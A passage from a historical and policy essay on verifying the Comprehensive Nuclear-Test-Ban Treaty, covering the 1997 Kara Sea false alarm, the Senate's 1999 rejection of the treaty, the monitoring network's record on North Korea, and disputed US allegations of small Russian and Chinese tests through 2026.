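The array in northern Norway that would have given the best recording was out of service that day. According to Sykes, the American government first located the event with only two stations, both in southern Scandinavia, and someone entered the location of an old nuclear test for the new event. On 18 August the CIA issued a high-priority alert that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to hear a strong complaint, and the senior American diplomat in Moscow delivered another. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Russia denied the charge and demanded an apology.

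The CIA was not alone in first suspecting an explosion. Sykes writes that the data centre set up for the treaty within hours placed the event well offshore. But Ringdal (1997), in *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997*, reported that the centre's initial analysis allowed for a location on land and found signals similar to those of an explosion. Both accounts can be right if the centre's best estimate was at sea and its margin of error included part of the island.

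*The Washington Times* broke the story on 28 August. The administration's first public comment, which the Arms Control Association printed, referred to an event "with explosive characteristics" near the test range. Mikhailov, then minister of atomic energy, called it "an ordinary earthquake" in the Kara Sea.

Seismologists soon agreed with him. The gap between the arrival of P-waves and S-waves at a station in northern Finland put the source at least 80 kilometres east of the test site, and their balance at high frequencies matched the region's earthquakes rather than its nuclear explosions. Within weeks, analysts in the United States, Norway, France and Britain had identified the event as a small earthquake. A commentary in *Nature* that October, *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (1997), concluded that the technical systems had passed "with flying colours" but that American agencies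 "could have done better". Yet two months after the event, Robert Bell of the National Security Council was still telling reporters that its origin was ambiguous.

In a statement on 4 November, the CIA released the findings of an independent panel, which concluded that the event "was not nuclear" and almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity at the test site. According to the statement, however, experts could not say with certainty whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. Sykes objected that a chemical explosion in the sea would have produced a large peak in the seismic spectrum, but nobody had observed one. He also complained that the agency never admitted rushing its first judgement.

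Treaty supporters treated the episode as a success. In March 1998 John Holum, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a Senate hearing that remote sensors alone had ruled out a nuclear explosion, even though the signal was equivalent to only 100 tons of TNT. (Sykes put it at about 50 tons.) His testimony is in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998). The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) was more critical, because the government took over two months to rule out a test when the location already pointed strongly to an earthquake.

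The Americans had raised a false alarm, mostly because of hasty analysis, but they had not missed a test. A sceptic could still fairly say that they had misread an event in one of the best-monitored regions in the world. Sykes predicted in that autumn's FAS Public Interest Report that the accusation would play a key role in the debate over whether the treaty was verifiable.

### The vote is scheduled and the CIA's doubts leak

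Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. For two years Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to consider it until the administration submitted two unrelated agreements, one on missile defence and one on climate change. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators asked Helms for hearings, and in September one of them, Byron Dorgan, threatened to hold up the Senate's other business.

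The treaty's opponents were better prepared than its supporters knew. Staff working for Senators Jon Kyl and Paul Coverdell had spent months secretly compiling briefing books, which they gave only to senators likely to vote no. At the end of September Lott suddenly offered a vote. The Democrats accepted on 1 October because they feared that the Senate would otherwise not consider the treaty until 2001. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* gives the terms as 18 hours of debate and a vote as early as 12 October.

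On 3 October *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. The newspaper said that Russia had twice in September carried out what might have been nuclear explosions on Novaya Zemlya, and that the agency's analysts could not reach a firm conclusion about either.

Senators disagreed about what the CIA had concluded. On 6 October John Warner, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said that new information had convinced the intelligence agencies to update their 1997 estimate of how well they could monitor the treaty, and that they expected to finish around the end of the year. Senator Dorgan replied that he had spoken to the CIA's director and that no new assessment existed. Both statements are in that day's Congressional Record, and they could both be true, because the agencies may have judged the old estimate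 out of date without having written a new one. If so, the Senate was about to vote a few months before the agencies expected to finish their review.

Public data already limited the likely size of any explosion on one of the two suspicious dates, which *The Washington Times* gave as 8 and 23 September. Norwegian seismologists continuously calculate the smallest event that their network would probably detect at the Russian site, a threshold that changes with background noise. On 23 September the threshold was magnitude 1.84, and the network detected nothing. Sykes estimated that any tamped explosion that day must have had a yield of less than about one ton, and that a fully decoupled one in hard rock was unlikely to have exceeded 15 tons.

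The formula for the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan gives a rough check, although these yields are far below those of the tests behind it:

log₁₀ Y = (1.84 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ −3.5

That makes Y about 0.0003 kilotons, or a third of a ton, which agrees with Sykes's limit. His figure of 15 tons implies that a cavity would weaken the signal about fifteenfold, close to what the Sterling test showed at high frequencies. Even with Sterling's low-frequency factor of 70, the limit would be about 70 tons. That is a seventh of the size of the half-kiloton tests that the JASON panel had thought of little use.

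Sykes gave no estimate for 8 September and acknowledged that the limit would be somewhat higher on other days. His numbers are upper limits, so they cannot show that the yield was zero. The CIA could have accepted all of them and still truthfully said that it could not confirm compliance with a zero-yield ban.

### Could others hide useful tests?

Senate committees held hearings from 5 to 7 October. According to Sykes, only General John Gordon, the CIA's deputy director, testified specifically about verification, and he spoke in a closed session. The public witnesses discussed both whether other countries could hide small tests and whether American weapons would stay reliable without testing.

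Supporters and opponents agreed more than their speeches suggested about whether a country could cheat without detection. Cohen said that it could, but argued that the United States needed to detect only a level of testing that could undermine its deterrent. An occasional small secret test by Russia or China would probably be meant to check a repair to an existing warhead. Developing an advanced new warhead would take a larger programme, which would be easier to detect. Drell told the Senate that the United States could monitor any testing that might undercut its security "in time to take prompt and effective counteraction".

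Garwin expected the international network to have a good chance of detecting a 1-kiloton test anywhere. It might sometimes miss a 100-ton test, but he thought a test that small would have little value. A country can build a simple but heavy fission bomb, like the one dropped on Hiroshima, without testing it. The wartime bombs weighed about 9,000 pounds and yielded 15 to 20 kilotons. A hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1957 weighed about 400 pounds and yielded 74 kilotons. To develop a similar weapon, a country would need to explode the fission stage at full power and ignite part of the second stage. The JASON panel had found that such a test would have to exceed about 10 kilotons to be useful.

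American testing supports him. Sykes cites a count of American tests from 1980 to 1984 in which only about 5 per cent had yields below 1 kiloton, and the most common yields were between 7 and 20 kilotons. But the United States was then free to test at up to 150 kilotons, and a country confined to small tests might find more use for them.

Robinson disagreed with Garwin about the value of tests below a kiloton. He thought they could be useful for some kinds of design, and that monitors in most of the world would probably never be able to identify them. He called the combination of the international network, American intelligence and on-site inspection "impressive, but less than perfect". He worried most that the United States would obey the ban strictly while others experimented up to the limit of detection, which would put it at "an intolerable disadvantage".

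He suggested that the treaty's parties might treat that limit as the real standard and let everyone experiment below it. This would have made the rules equal but also restored the exemption that countries without nuclear weapons had resisted before 1995. Some disputes would still have remained, since the limit varies from place to place and, as the Norwegian figures show, from day to day.

Critics also doubted that inspections would help, for reasons that did not depend on how good the seismology was. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection. In *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT* (1999), Richard Lugar, a Republican with a long record of supporting arms control, compared this unfavourably with the treaty on chemical weapons, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Robinson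 doubted that any country would let inspectors catch it "red-handed".

Lugar's technical claims were weaker. He said it was commonly understood that the United States could not detect explosions below "a few kilotons". That might be true of a decoupled test, but not of a tamped one. He also repeated a press report that Russia was muffling its suspected tests in a large granite cave. Sykes answers that the test site itself has no granite, and that large, deep caves usually fill with water, so they would not muffle a test.

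### Would American weapons still work?

The second doubt concerned warheads the United States already had. Under stockpile stewardship, engineers take weapons apart each year to look for defects, and scientists use laboratory experiments and computer simulations to judge whether those defects matter. The programme cost $4.5 billion a year, and some of its main tools would not be ready for about a decade.

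James Schlesinger, who as defence secretary in 1974 had insisted that any limit on test yields be at least 150 kilotons, was the most prominent witness against the treaty. He and five other former defence secretaries, including Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, wrote to the Senate's leaders that confidence in the weapons "would inevitably decline" under a test ban. Most of their letter is about ageing parts, untested replacements and the loss of people with testing experience. They discussed verification only near the end, after reliability and proliferation, and said that hidden tests below a kiloton could be militarily useful.

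The secretaries' strongest evidence was that about a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems found after deployment. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* cites a 1996 study by the three laboratories in response. The study found that nuclear tests had revealed less than 1 per cent of some 830 defects identified between 1958 and 1993. This is a good reply to Lott's claim that testing is required to find problems, but it is less relevant to the secretaries' point that engineers had needed tests to find out whether a repair worked.

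Garwin argued that some problems had led to tests only because officials chose to replace a warhead with a different design. He said engineers could instead remake a faulty part to its original specifications any number of times, and it would be as good as new. The former secretaries had argued that exact copies would be impossible, because suppliers go out of business, factories change their methods and new environmental rules forbid some of the old chemicals. The disagreement was partly about manufacturing, and nobody could settle it in a week of hearings.

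The directors of the three weapons laboratories mainly discussed the reliability of the weapons when they testified on 7 October, according to *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions* (Ellis, 1999), a State Department report of the hearing. Their testimony does not support the common belief that they opposed the treaty as unverifiable. John Browne of Los Alamos called maintaining the weapons without tests "an unprecedented technical challenge", but was confident that a fully supported programme could do it. Bruce Tarter of Livermore compared the yearly inspections to a medical check-up, and said the weapons had passed three times and would pass again that year.

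When Senator Carl Levin pressed them, all three directors said they supported the treaty if Congress fully funded stewardship and the Senate adopted the six safeguards. In a joint statement the next day, they repeated their confidence in the programme but added that there could never be a guarantee.

Robinson fits the common belief most closely. He called zero yield "unverifiable" and advised against accepting limits that other countries could observe less strictly, which is hard to reconcile with supporting this treaty. But he too spent most of his statement on maintaining the weapons. He also complained that people in the administration had described the directors' support without mentioning its conditions.

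Both camps made the directors' position sound simpler than it was. Treaty supporters' list of endorsements, which Senator Joseph Biden put into the record, named all three directors without any conditions. The list appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000), along with a document headed "Former Laboratory Directors oppose the CTBT", which may be one source of the confusion. In the Congressional Record for 12 October, Senator Bob Smith of New Hampshire reads out Browne's remarks about the limits of computer simulation and how little scientists knew about the ageing of plutonium.

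| Speaker | Could others hide tests? | Would American weapons stay reliable? | Position on the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Yes, but not enough to undermine the US deterrent | Yes, with stewardship and safeguards | For |
| Drell | Not tests that threatened US security | Yes, according to the panel he led | For |
| Garwin | Yes, but with little benefit | Yes, by remaking parts | For |
| Browne and Tarter | Not their main subject | Probably, with full funding | For, with conditions |
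| Robinson | Yes, and some could be useful | Possibly, but without a guarantee | For, with conditions, but warned against unequal observance |
| Schlesinger | Yes, and some could be useful | Confidence would decline | Against |
| Lugar | Yes, up to a few kilotons | Not convinced | Against |

Perfect monitoring would have removed Robinson's fear that countries would observe the treaty unequally, but not Schlesinger's doubts about the condition of American warheads, which monitoring does not measure. Opponents often combined the two concerns. Smith, for example, argued that if other countries tested in secret while American weapons aged without tests, the United States would gradually lose its lead.

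### The debate and the vote

The Congressional Record for 8 October shows that Kyl opened the case against the treaty with the former secretaries' argument about reliability. Lott also began with stewardship and came to verification later, when he made his claim about a hidden 70-kiloton test. He nevertheless said that the flaws in verification alone were "sufficient reason" to vote no. Four days later Smith listed three objections and said that the risk to the American arsenal was perhaps the most important.

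Senator Arlen Specter, one of the few Republicans who supported the treaty, said that Warner told Republican senators at lunch on 5 October, before most of the hearings had taken place, that there was an adequate record for a negative vote. Specter said he later asked Warner whether there was also an adequate record for voting yes, and Warner replied that there was, depending on how one looked at it.

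By then the treaty's supporters knew they would lose and tried to postpone the vote. Three former senior officials, Henry Kissinger, Brent Scowcroft and John Deutch, had urged a delay because the treaty could not take effect soon whatever the Senate did. Clinton requested a postponement in writing on 11 October, but would not promise to set the treaty aside for the rest of his presidency. The next day 62 senators signed a letter favoring a delay. Changing the schedule required the consent of all 100 senators, and a small group that included Helms, Kyl and Smith refused. An attempt to overrule them by majority vote failed because Republicans voted together.

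On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes for, 51 against and Robert Byrd voting "present". The treaty needed 67 votes to pass.

### How much verification mattered

The outcome may have been settled a month before the vote. Kyl later said that 34 senators, just enough to block a treaty, had been persuaded by 14 September to vote no. That was nine days before the second suspicious event on Novaya Zemlya and almost three weeks before the leak to *The Washington Post*. If he was right, neither the leak nor the hearings caused the defeat, although they could have made it larger.

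Kyl had an interest in presenting his campaign as effective, and private commitments can change. Verification could also have influenced senators who decided early. Congressional staff had received a briefing on the CIA's doubts before Lott scheduled the vote, though it is not clear how long before. Sykes says that the officials who mishandled the Kara Sea event "undoubtedly" misinformed senators in 1999 as well. This is plausible because the CIA did not fully correct its mistake, but he offers no direct evidence of what those officials told anyone.

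The hearings and the leak were more likely to influence the 17 or so opponents who had not committed themselves by mid-September. Lugar was probably the most important of these. He announced his opposition on 7 October and gave verification as one of his three main reasons. The State Department's International Information Programs reported that his announcement further reduced the treaty's already slim chances. Three other influential Republicans, Warner, Domenici and Hagel, had come out against the treaty by the end of the next day.

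The letter asking for a delay suggests that some senators would rather not have rejected the treaty. Fifty-one senators voted against it and 49 did not, so at least 13 of the letter's 62 signatories must have voted against it. But even if every signatory had voted yes, the treaty would have been five votes short of the 67 it needed.

Party divided the Senate much more sharply than the testimony did. No Democrat voted against the treaty, and only four of the 54 Republicans voted for it. Senators who had each weighed the seismology and weapons physics independently would probably not have split so closely along party lines. The day after the vote, in *The President's News Conference* (1999), Clinton blamed "partisan politics of the worst kind". Lott denied this and said some of the Senate's most thoughtful members had found the treaty unverifiable and fundamentally flawed. The two explanations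 overlap, because the parties already differed over how far to trust arms control. Specter recalled that senators had been "pretty well lined up on philosophical grounds" as early as 1982.

The administration also campaigned badly. It never appointed anyone to lead the effort, gave much of its attention to impeachment and the war over Kosovo, and began lobbying in earnest only after the Democrats had agreed to the vote. Lugar complained that presidential leadership had been "almost entirely absent" and that many senators knew little about the treaty. Biden counted one day of hearings in the Foreign Relations Committee, compared with 23 for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Senators who knew little about seismology had no time to check a claim like Lott's, and nobody challenged it on the floor.

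Doubts about verification therefore seem to have been a secondary cause of the treaty's defeat. Opponents could truthfully argue that no one could confirm compliance with a zero-yield ban, and the leak made that argument seem urgent. But they usually put the reliability of US nuclear weapons first, and party loyalty and early lobbying had probably secured enough votes to defeat the treaty before most senators had heard any evidence.

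The Senate had approved the treaties of 1963 and 1974, which were easier to monitor and let the laboratories keep testing. The 1996 treaty was harder to monitor and would have ended testing, so either difference could explain why it failed. Cohen's testimony more clearly separates doubts about verification from doubts about maintaining the arsenal without tests. He was satisfied that the United States could detect any testing that mattered, but when Senator Olympia Snowe asked whether he would support the treaty without stockpile stewardship, he said no.

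## What monitoring has caught and missed since 1999

The countries that had signed the treaty kept building its monitoring network after the Senate's vote in October 1999, and the network's record since then can be used to check what senators heard that month. The network has detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea has announced. Its data cannot settle whether Russia and China have carried out much smaller tests, as the United States now alleges.

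### The International Monitoring System

The International Monitoring System is planned to have 321 stations and 16 supporting laboratories. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), based in Vienna, runs it provisionally. Three stations had passed certification by October 2000, and 264 had by February 2011. In February 2026 the CTBTO (2026) counted 307 certified facilities of the 337 planned, including laboratories. The National Research Council assessed what each monitoring technology could do.

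| Technology | Stations planned | What they record | Capability, as assessed in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Waves in the ground | Tamped explosions well below 1 kt anywhere |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low to hear | 1 kt in the air over 90 to 95 per cent of the Earth, once complete |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans | 10 tons or less under water, and under 1 ton in most oceans |
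| Radionuclide | 80, half of them also fitted to detect xenon gas | Radioactive dust and gas | About a 97 per cent chance of detecting a 1 kt test in the air within two weeks |

By late 2007, with only 38 primary stations sending data, the seismic network was already doing better than its design goal of about magnitude 4, or roughly 1 kiloton for a tamped explosion. It could do better still if the auxiliary stations sent data continuously, as the primary stations do. The treaty lets analysts use the auxiliary stations only on request, so they help to study events that the primary stations have already detected.

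The CTBTO's analysts publish lists of events and screen out those that look like earthquakes, but they leave each government to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The United States also has its own monitoring system, which is generally more sensitive. Much of that system is secret, which limits what American officials can show anyone they are trying to persuade.

Identification has improved even more than detection. Seismologists can now tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing high-frequency P-waves and S-waves at stations within about 1,600 kilometres. This has worked for explosions of only a few tons. One or two nearby stations may be enough to identify an event, but locating it takes three. The quarrel over inspections in the 1960s was about events that monitors could detect but not identify. Such events have therefore become much rarer where both kinds of wave travel well.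 In places like the Middle East, where S-waves fade quickly, identification is still harder than detection.

### Inspections nobody can order

The treaty provides for on-site inspections of events that remain ambiguous, but only after it enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing.

An inspection could cover up to 1,000 square kilometres and last 60 days, with a possible 70-day extension. Inspectors would first narrow the search by looking for disturbed ground and listening for aftershocks, then sample the soil for radioactive xenon and argon, which seep up through cracks. The National Research Council thought they would probably find these gases if they worked within about 150 days of a 1-kiloton test. They would need approval from a majority of the treaty's executive council to drill for samples. The host country could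 close off up to 50 square kilometres, in patches of no more than 4 square kilometres each, though this might show the inspectors where to look.

The CTBTO rehearsed an on-site inspection in 2008 at the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, but it has never been able to carry out a real one.

### The reviews of 2002 and 2012

The National Academies reviewed the treaty's technical side in 2002 and again in 2012. The 2002 committee concluded that a completed network would detect and identify tests of 1 kiloton or more in any environment if nobody tried to hide them. It also thought that no country could be confident of hiding a test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons.

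In 2012 the National Research Council considered detection from the evader's point of view. Monitors usually quote the yield they would detect 90 per cent of the time. But a government that fears exposure will want a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection, so it must test at about a third of that yield. Even then, its chance of hiding three tests in a row is only 73 per cent.

| Monitors | Magnitude detected 90% of the time | Tamped yield detected 90% of the time | Largest yield with a 90% chance of escape, tamped | The same, in a hard-rock cavity | The same, in a salt cavity |
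|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stations within about 1,600 km | 2.8 | 20 tons | 6 tons | 100 to 200 tons | 400 tons |
| Distant stations: Asia, Europe, North Africa, North America | 3.4 | 90 tons | 40 tons | 0.7 to 1.4 kt | 2.5 kt |
| Distant stations: rest of the world | 3.8 | 200 tons | 90 tons | 1.8 to 3.6 kt | 6.2 kt |

These yields are for old, cold rock, like that under North Korea, most of Russia and large parts of China. In Iran and much of Turkey, where waves travel less well, a 90-ton threshold becomes about 220 tons. The last two columns assume that a cavity works as well as possible, and the committee warned against taking them as practical limits. For example, the salt column assumes the full factor of 70, which nobody has achieved with an explosion of a kiloton or more.

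The committee formally found that a country might hide a test of less than a few kilotons in general, but no more than a few hundred tons where monitoring is good. Its seismologists thought it not credible that anyone could hide a decoupled test above about 1 kiloton. The two statements differ mainly because they assume different numbers of nearby stations. Russia's test site on Novaya Zemlya is among the best-monitored places. A tamped explosion of 5 to 15 tons can be detected there, and a country testing in a good hard-rock cavity could count on hiding 200 tons at most.

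Mining explosions would hide a nuclear test less well than had seemed likely in 2002. Miners fire their charges in a rapid sequence, which seismologists can tell from a single blast. The test would also need a yield less than a tenth that of the explosions masking it, which limits tests hidden this way to about 10 to 50 tons.

### North Korea's six tests

Monitors faced their first real trial on 9 October 2006, when North Korea tested a nuclear device. The table gives rough yields, calculated with the formula used for the main Soviet test site. The National Research Council considers that formula suitable for North Korea too.

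| Date | Magnitude (mb) | Yield from the formula | Evidence besides the seismic waves and North Korea's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 kt | American aircraft collected radioactive debris; a station in Canada detected xenon |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1 kt | No radioactive trace |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 kt | A station in Japan detected xenon about eight weeks later |
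| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 kt | No clear radioactive trace |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 kt | No clear radioactive trace |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 kt | Satellite radar showed that the mountain above had shifted |

Many published yield estimates are higher, because North Korea fired its tests under a mountain, deeper than usual for their size, and depth weakens the seismic signal. American intelligence put the 2006 test at less than a kiloton.

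That first test matters most to the 1999 argument because Lott had told the Senate that the network would miss a 1-kiloton explosion. Seven years later, an incomplete network readily detected and located a smaller one in a country that had never tested before. Monitoring at the site has since become far more sensitive. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) describes more than 20 small tremors that the CTBTO's analysts found there between January and October 2021, almost all below magnitude 3 and visible at only two of the network's stations.

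The test was an easy case in other ways. North Korea had said it would test, took no known steps to muffle the explosion, and announced the result. Monitors have not had to detect a test of that size that a country tried to hide and then denied.

The tests also exposed a weakness in how the CTBTO screened out earthquakes, which it did partly by comparing surface waves with P-waves, the method that had transformed monitoring in the 1960s. The screening rule was based on experience in Nevada and Kazakhstan and proved less general than it had seemed. The 2006 and 2009 tests were nearly screened out as earthquakes. High-frequency waves recorded nearby still identified them as explosions, and the organisation changed the rule in 2010.

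Monitors clearly detected radioactive gas, the only direct proof from a distance that an explosion was nuclear, after only two of the six tests. The 2012 committee had expected detectable xenon from at least half of tests near or above a kiloton. Six tests are too few to prove the committee wrong, but they show that monitors cannot rely on getting such proof.

### The allegations against Russia

In May 2019 Robert Ashley, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was probably not keeping to zero yield. The US government soon said more firmly that Russia had carried out experiments that released nuclear energy. It has repeated the charge in its arms-control compliance reports without publishing the evidence.

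A month after Ashley spoke, a group of senior advisers to the CTBTO (2019) replied that every signatory understood the treaty to mean zero yield. Their reply answers the legal doubt Lott raised in 1999, but it does not establish what Russia had done at its test site.

Seismology is little help in detecting hydronuclear experiments, which have very small nuclear yields. Russia has historically applied the term to yields equivalent to up to 100 kilograms of explosive, while the American limit was about two kilograms. Viktor Mikhailov, the former atomic energy minister, catalogued 85 such experiments at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan between 1958 and 1989, and did not count them as nuclear tests. The United States carried out 46 during the moratorium that began in 1958, to check the safety of weapons already in production. A tester can contain such an experiment inside a steel vessel. The National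 Research Council thought that distant monitors would then probably detect nothing, and that even nearby observers might not be able to tell it from a permitted experiment.

The American case must therefore depend on other intelligence, and outsiders can neither confirm nor refute it. If the case is right, the monitoring network has still performed as its supporters promised, since Garwin told the Senate in 1999 that the network would very likely miss such tests. But countries would also have observed the ban unequally, as Paul Robinson feared.

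### The event of 22 June 2020

The accusation against China is easier for outsiders to assess, because it comes with a date, a time and a seismic record. In August 2019 the State Department had said only that China "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, one of them on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. In *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, Liang (2026) calls DiNanno's statement the first direct American charge that China had broken its obligations under the treaty.

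That day the CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected no event on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more detail, saying that a station in eastern Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 universal time. According to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

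The CTBTO then confirmed that its network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. It said they were far below the roughly 500 tons at which it can identify an explosion as consistent with a nuclear test, and that nobody could determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

The organisation's two statements are compatible: the network's instruments had recorded the 09:18 signals, but its reviewed bulletin had not listed them. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) found only one event for the region in the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin around that date. It had a magnitude of 3.87 and came more than an hour after the 09:18 signals, and Kitov thought it too strong to be the alleged test. The order of the statements matters because the signals were much easier to find once someone had said when to look, as with the Alaskan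 record of Rainier in 1957.

The figure of 500 tons is not directly comparable with the 90 tons the 2012 committee gave for Asia, because the committee's figure is for detection and the CTBTO's later statement was about identification. Kitov offers another reason for caution. From the number of events of each size, he estimates that the bulletin for this part of Asia leaves out many real events below about magnitude 4, or about 350 tons by the committee's formula for small explosions, and is complete only above that size.

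That formula gives a yield for the event itself:

log₁₀ Y = 2.75 − 4.45 = −1.7

The yield is then 0.02 kilotons, or 20 tons, for a tamped explosion. The State Department's estimate is 10 tons, and a factor-of-two difference is small for an event this weak. If China had used a hard-rock cavity to muffle the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, the actual yield would be 200 to 400 tons, based on the State Department's estimate.

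Independent analysts have been more cautious than Yeaw. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that also monitors Novaya Zemlya, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region with the strong P-waves and weak S-waves that an explosion would produce. But it warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it, and that it could not locate the source precisely. It concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, was equally inconclusive.

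Kitov searched the network's data again with a more sensitive technique, sliding the recorded wave of a known event along new recordings to look for a match. He says this can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. Over three days he found 30 weak events in the region, 12 of them on 22 June. Most were in places already known for earthquakes or industry, and at hours that suggested mining. His search is inconclusive because he did not know the alleged time. The technique also detects only events that resemble one already on file.

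*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), published by SWP, a German institute that advises the government and parliament, offers the strongest independent support for the charge. It accepts that the evidence is inconclusive, but argues that the double signal fits a muffled explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, and that a yield of 200 to 400 tons would be too large for the chemical explosions used in permitted experiments.

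Neither argument is as strong as it sounds. The yield estimate of hundreds of tons assumes that the explosion was decoupled, which is part of what SWP is trying to show. Without a cavity, 10 or 20 tons of explosive could have produced the signal, and the explosive could have been chemical. The collapse theory is possible, but a well-decoupled explosion leaves the surrounding rock largely intact, which makes a collapse less likely. The CTBTO's coordinates also place the two events about 60 kilometres apart, whereas a collapse would occur at the site of the explosion. Those coordinates may be badly wrong for signals this weak, in which case they are little evidence either way.

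China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. SWP finds it significant that Beijing has offered no convincing explanation of the signal. The lack of an explanation is weak evidence, because China is secretive about its nuclear programme and might have no explanation for a small earthquake.

On the public record, the event could have been a small nuclear test, a chemical explosion or an earthquake. The United States may know more than it has said. If it was a test, it was about as large as the 2012 committee thought a country might hide at a well-monitored site. A prompt inspection might have settled the question if monitors could have located the event closely enough, since a circular inspection area of 1,000 square kilometres has a radius of only 18 kilometres. Inspectors would now have to drill, because the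 gases are no longer useful as evidence. Half of any radioactive argon decays every 35 days, so practically none would be left after six years.

### What a small test can teach

Whether such tests matter depends on what a country can learn from them, which the 2012 committee set out by yield. A one-point safety test checks that a warhead will not produce a nuclear explosion if its chemical explosive goes off at a single point, as in a crash. An implosion weapon squeezes its nuclear material with explosives, and a boosted weapon adds a little fusion fuel to raise the yield.

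| Yield | Can a country hide it? | What a beginner could gain | What an experienced tester could also gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 ton | Probably | Experience with weapons physics | One-point safety; checks on some simple designs and computer codes |
| 1 to 100 tons | Depends on the place | One-point safety; work on unboosted designs | Weapons with yields well below 1 kt |
| 100 tons to 1 kt | Less likely, unless it muffles the test | Better implosion designs | Full tests of compact weapons up to 1 kt; some new implosion designs |
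| 1 to 10 kt | Unlikely | A start on boosted weapons | Boosted weapons and some small hydrogen bombs |
| Over 10 kt | No | Boosted weapons and hydrogen bombs, eventually | New kinds of hydrogen bomb |

The committee found no significant advantage for a country in carrying out tests of a few kilograms. The leaders of the American laboratories told it that they would rather spend the money on computer models and non-nuclear experiments. Russia may see more value in such small tests. Soviet physicists used about 40 of them between 1958 and 1963 to measure how uranium and plutonium behave under extreme pressure. The committee accepted that more of these tests could help Russia maintain or modernise its weapons, but did not think they would give it new strategic ones.

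Experts disagree more about how useful tests of hundreds of tons would be. SWP argues that China has more to gain from them than its rivals, because it has carried out only 45 tests, with poor instruments, compared with 1,054 American and 715 Soviet ones. A test of a few hundred tons would be unusually large for a safety test, but it could help China check its computer simulations and design small battlefield warheads, perhaps for a war over Taiwan. The committee had also thought that hidden tests might help Russia develop low-yield weapons that threatened American allies. But it believed that Russia could almost certainly build such weapons from old designs without testing, and that the United States could also respond without testing. It thought Russia or China would need several tests of many kilotons to develop a new strategic weapon, and that monitors would probably detect them.

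The experts mostly agree about the physics but disagree about whether a better small warhead changes the military balance. The military significance of the alleged Chinese explosion is harder to judge than that of the Russian experiments, because it depends on the yield. A 10-ton explosion would be of modest use, while a 400-ton explosion could have tested a complete small weapon.

### The treaty in 2026

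Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to put itself on an equal footing with the United States. It became the ninth country whose ratification the treaty still needs to enter into force. Of the other eight, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. In February 2026 the CTBTO counted 187 signatories and 178 ratifications. Tonga has since ratified (CTBTO, *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*), and by October there were 188 signatories.

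On 30 October 2025, President Donald Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon played down the announcement. The following February, DiNanno mentioned it immediately before accusing China. Under a Clinton-era directive, the government could carry out a simple test within six to ten months, but a fully instrumented one would take two to three years. SWP reports that most experts think China would gain the most if everyone resumed testing, because it has the least data.

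Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, said in a September 2026 speech that the administration had taken no active steps that year towards a nuclear explosion, though he believed it was still exploring its options (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). In October he said that no state was openly violating the treaty. The last test that any country has announced was North Korea's, in September 2017.

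Better seismometers will not resolve the accusations about the smallest tests, because the evidence is at the test sites. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who then ran the American nuclear weapons agency, proposed that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to each other's permitted experiments to confirm that there had been no self-sustaining chain reaction. The Biden administration also invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to its site in Nevada, but China and Russia declined.

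## Whether the doubts were accurate and whether they were self-fulfilling

American doubts about policing a test ban go back almost seventy years, long enough for later evidence to show whether most of them were accurate. People who were confident that monitors could police a ban also made mistakes, so the table covers both groups.

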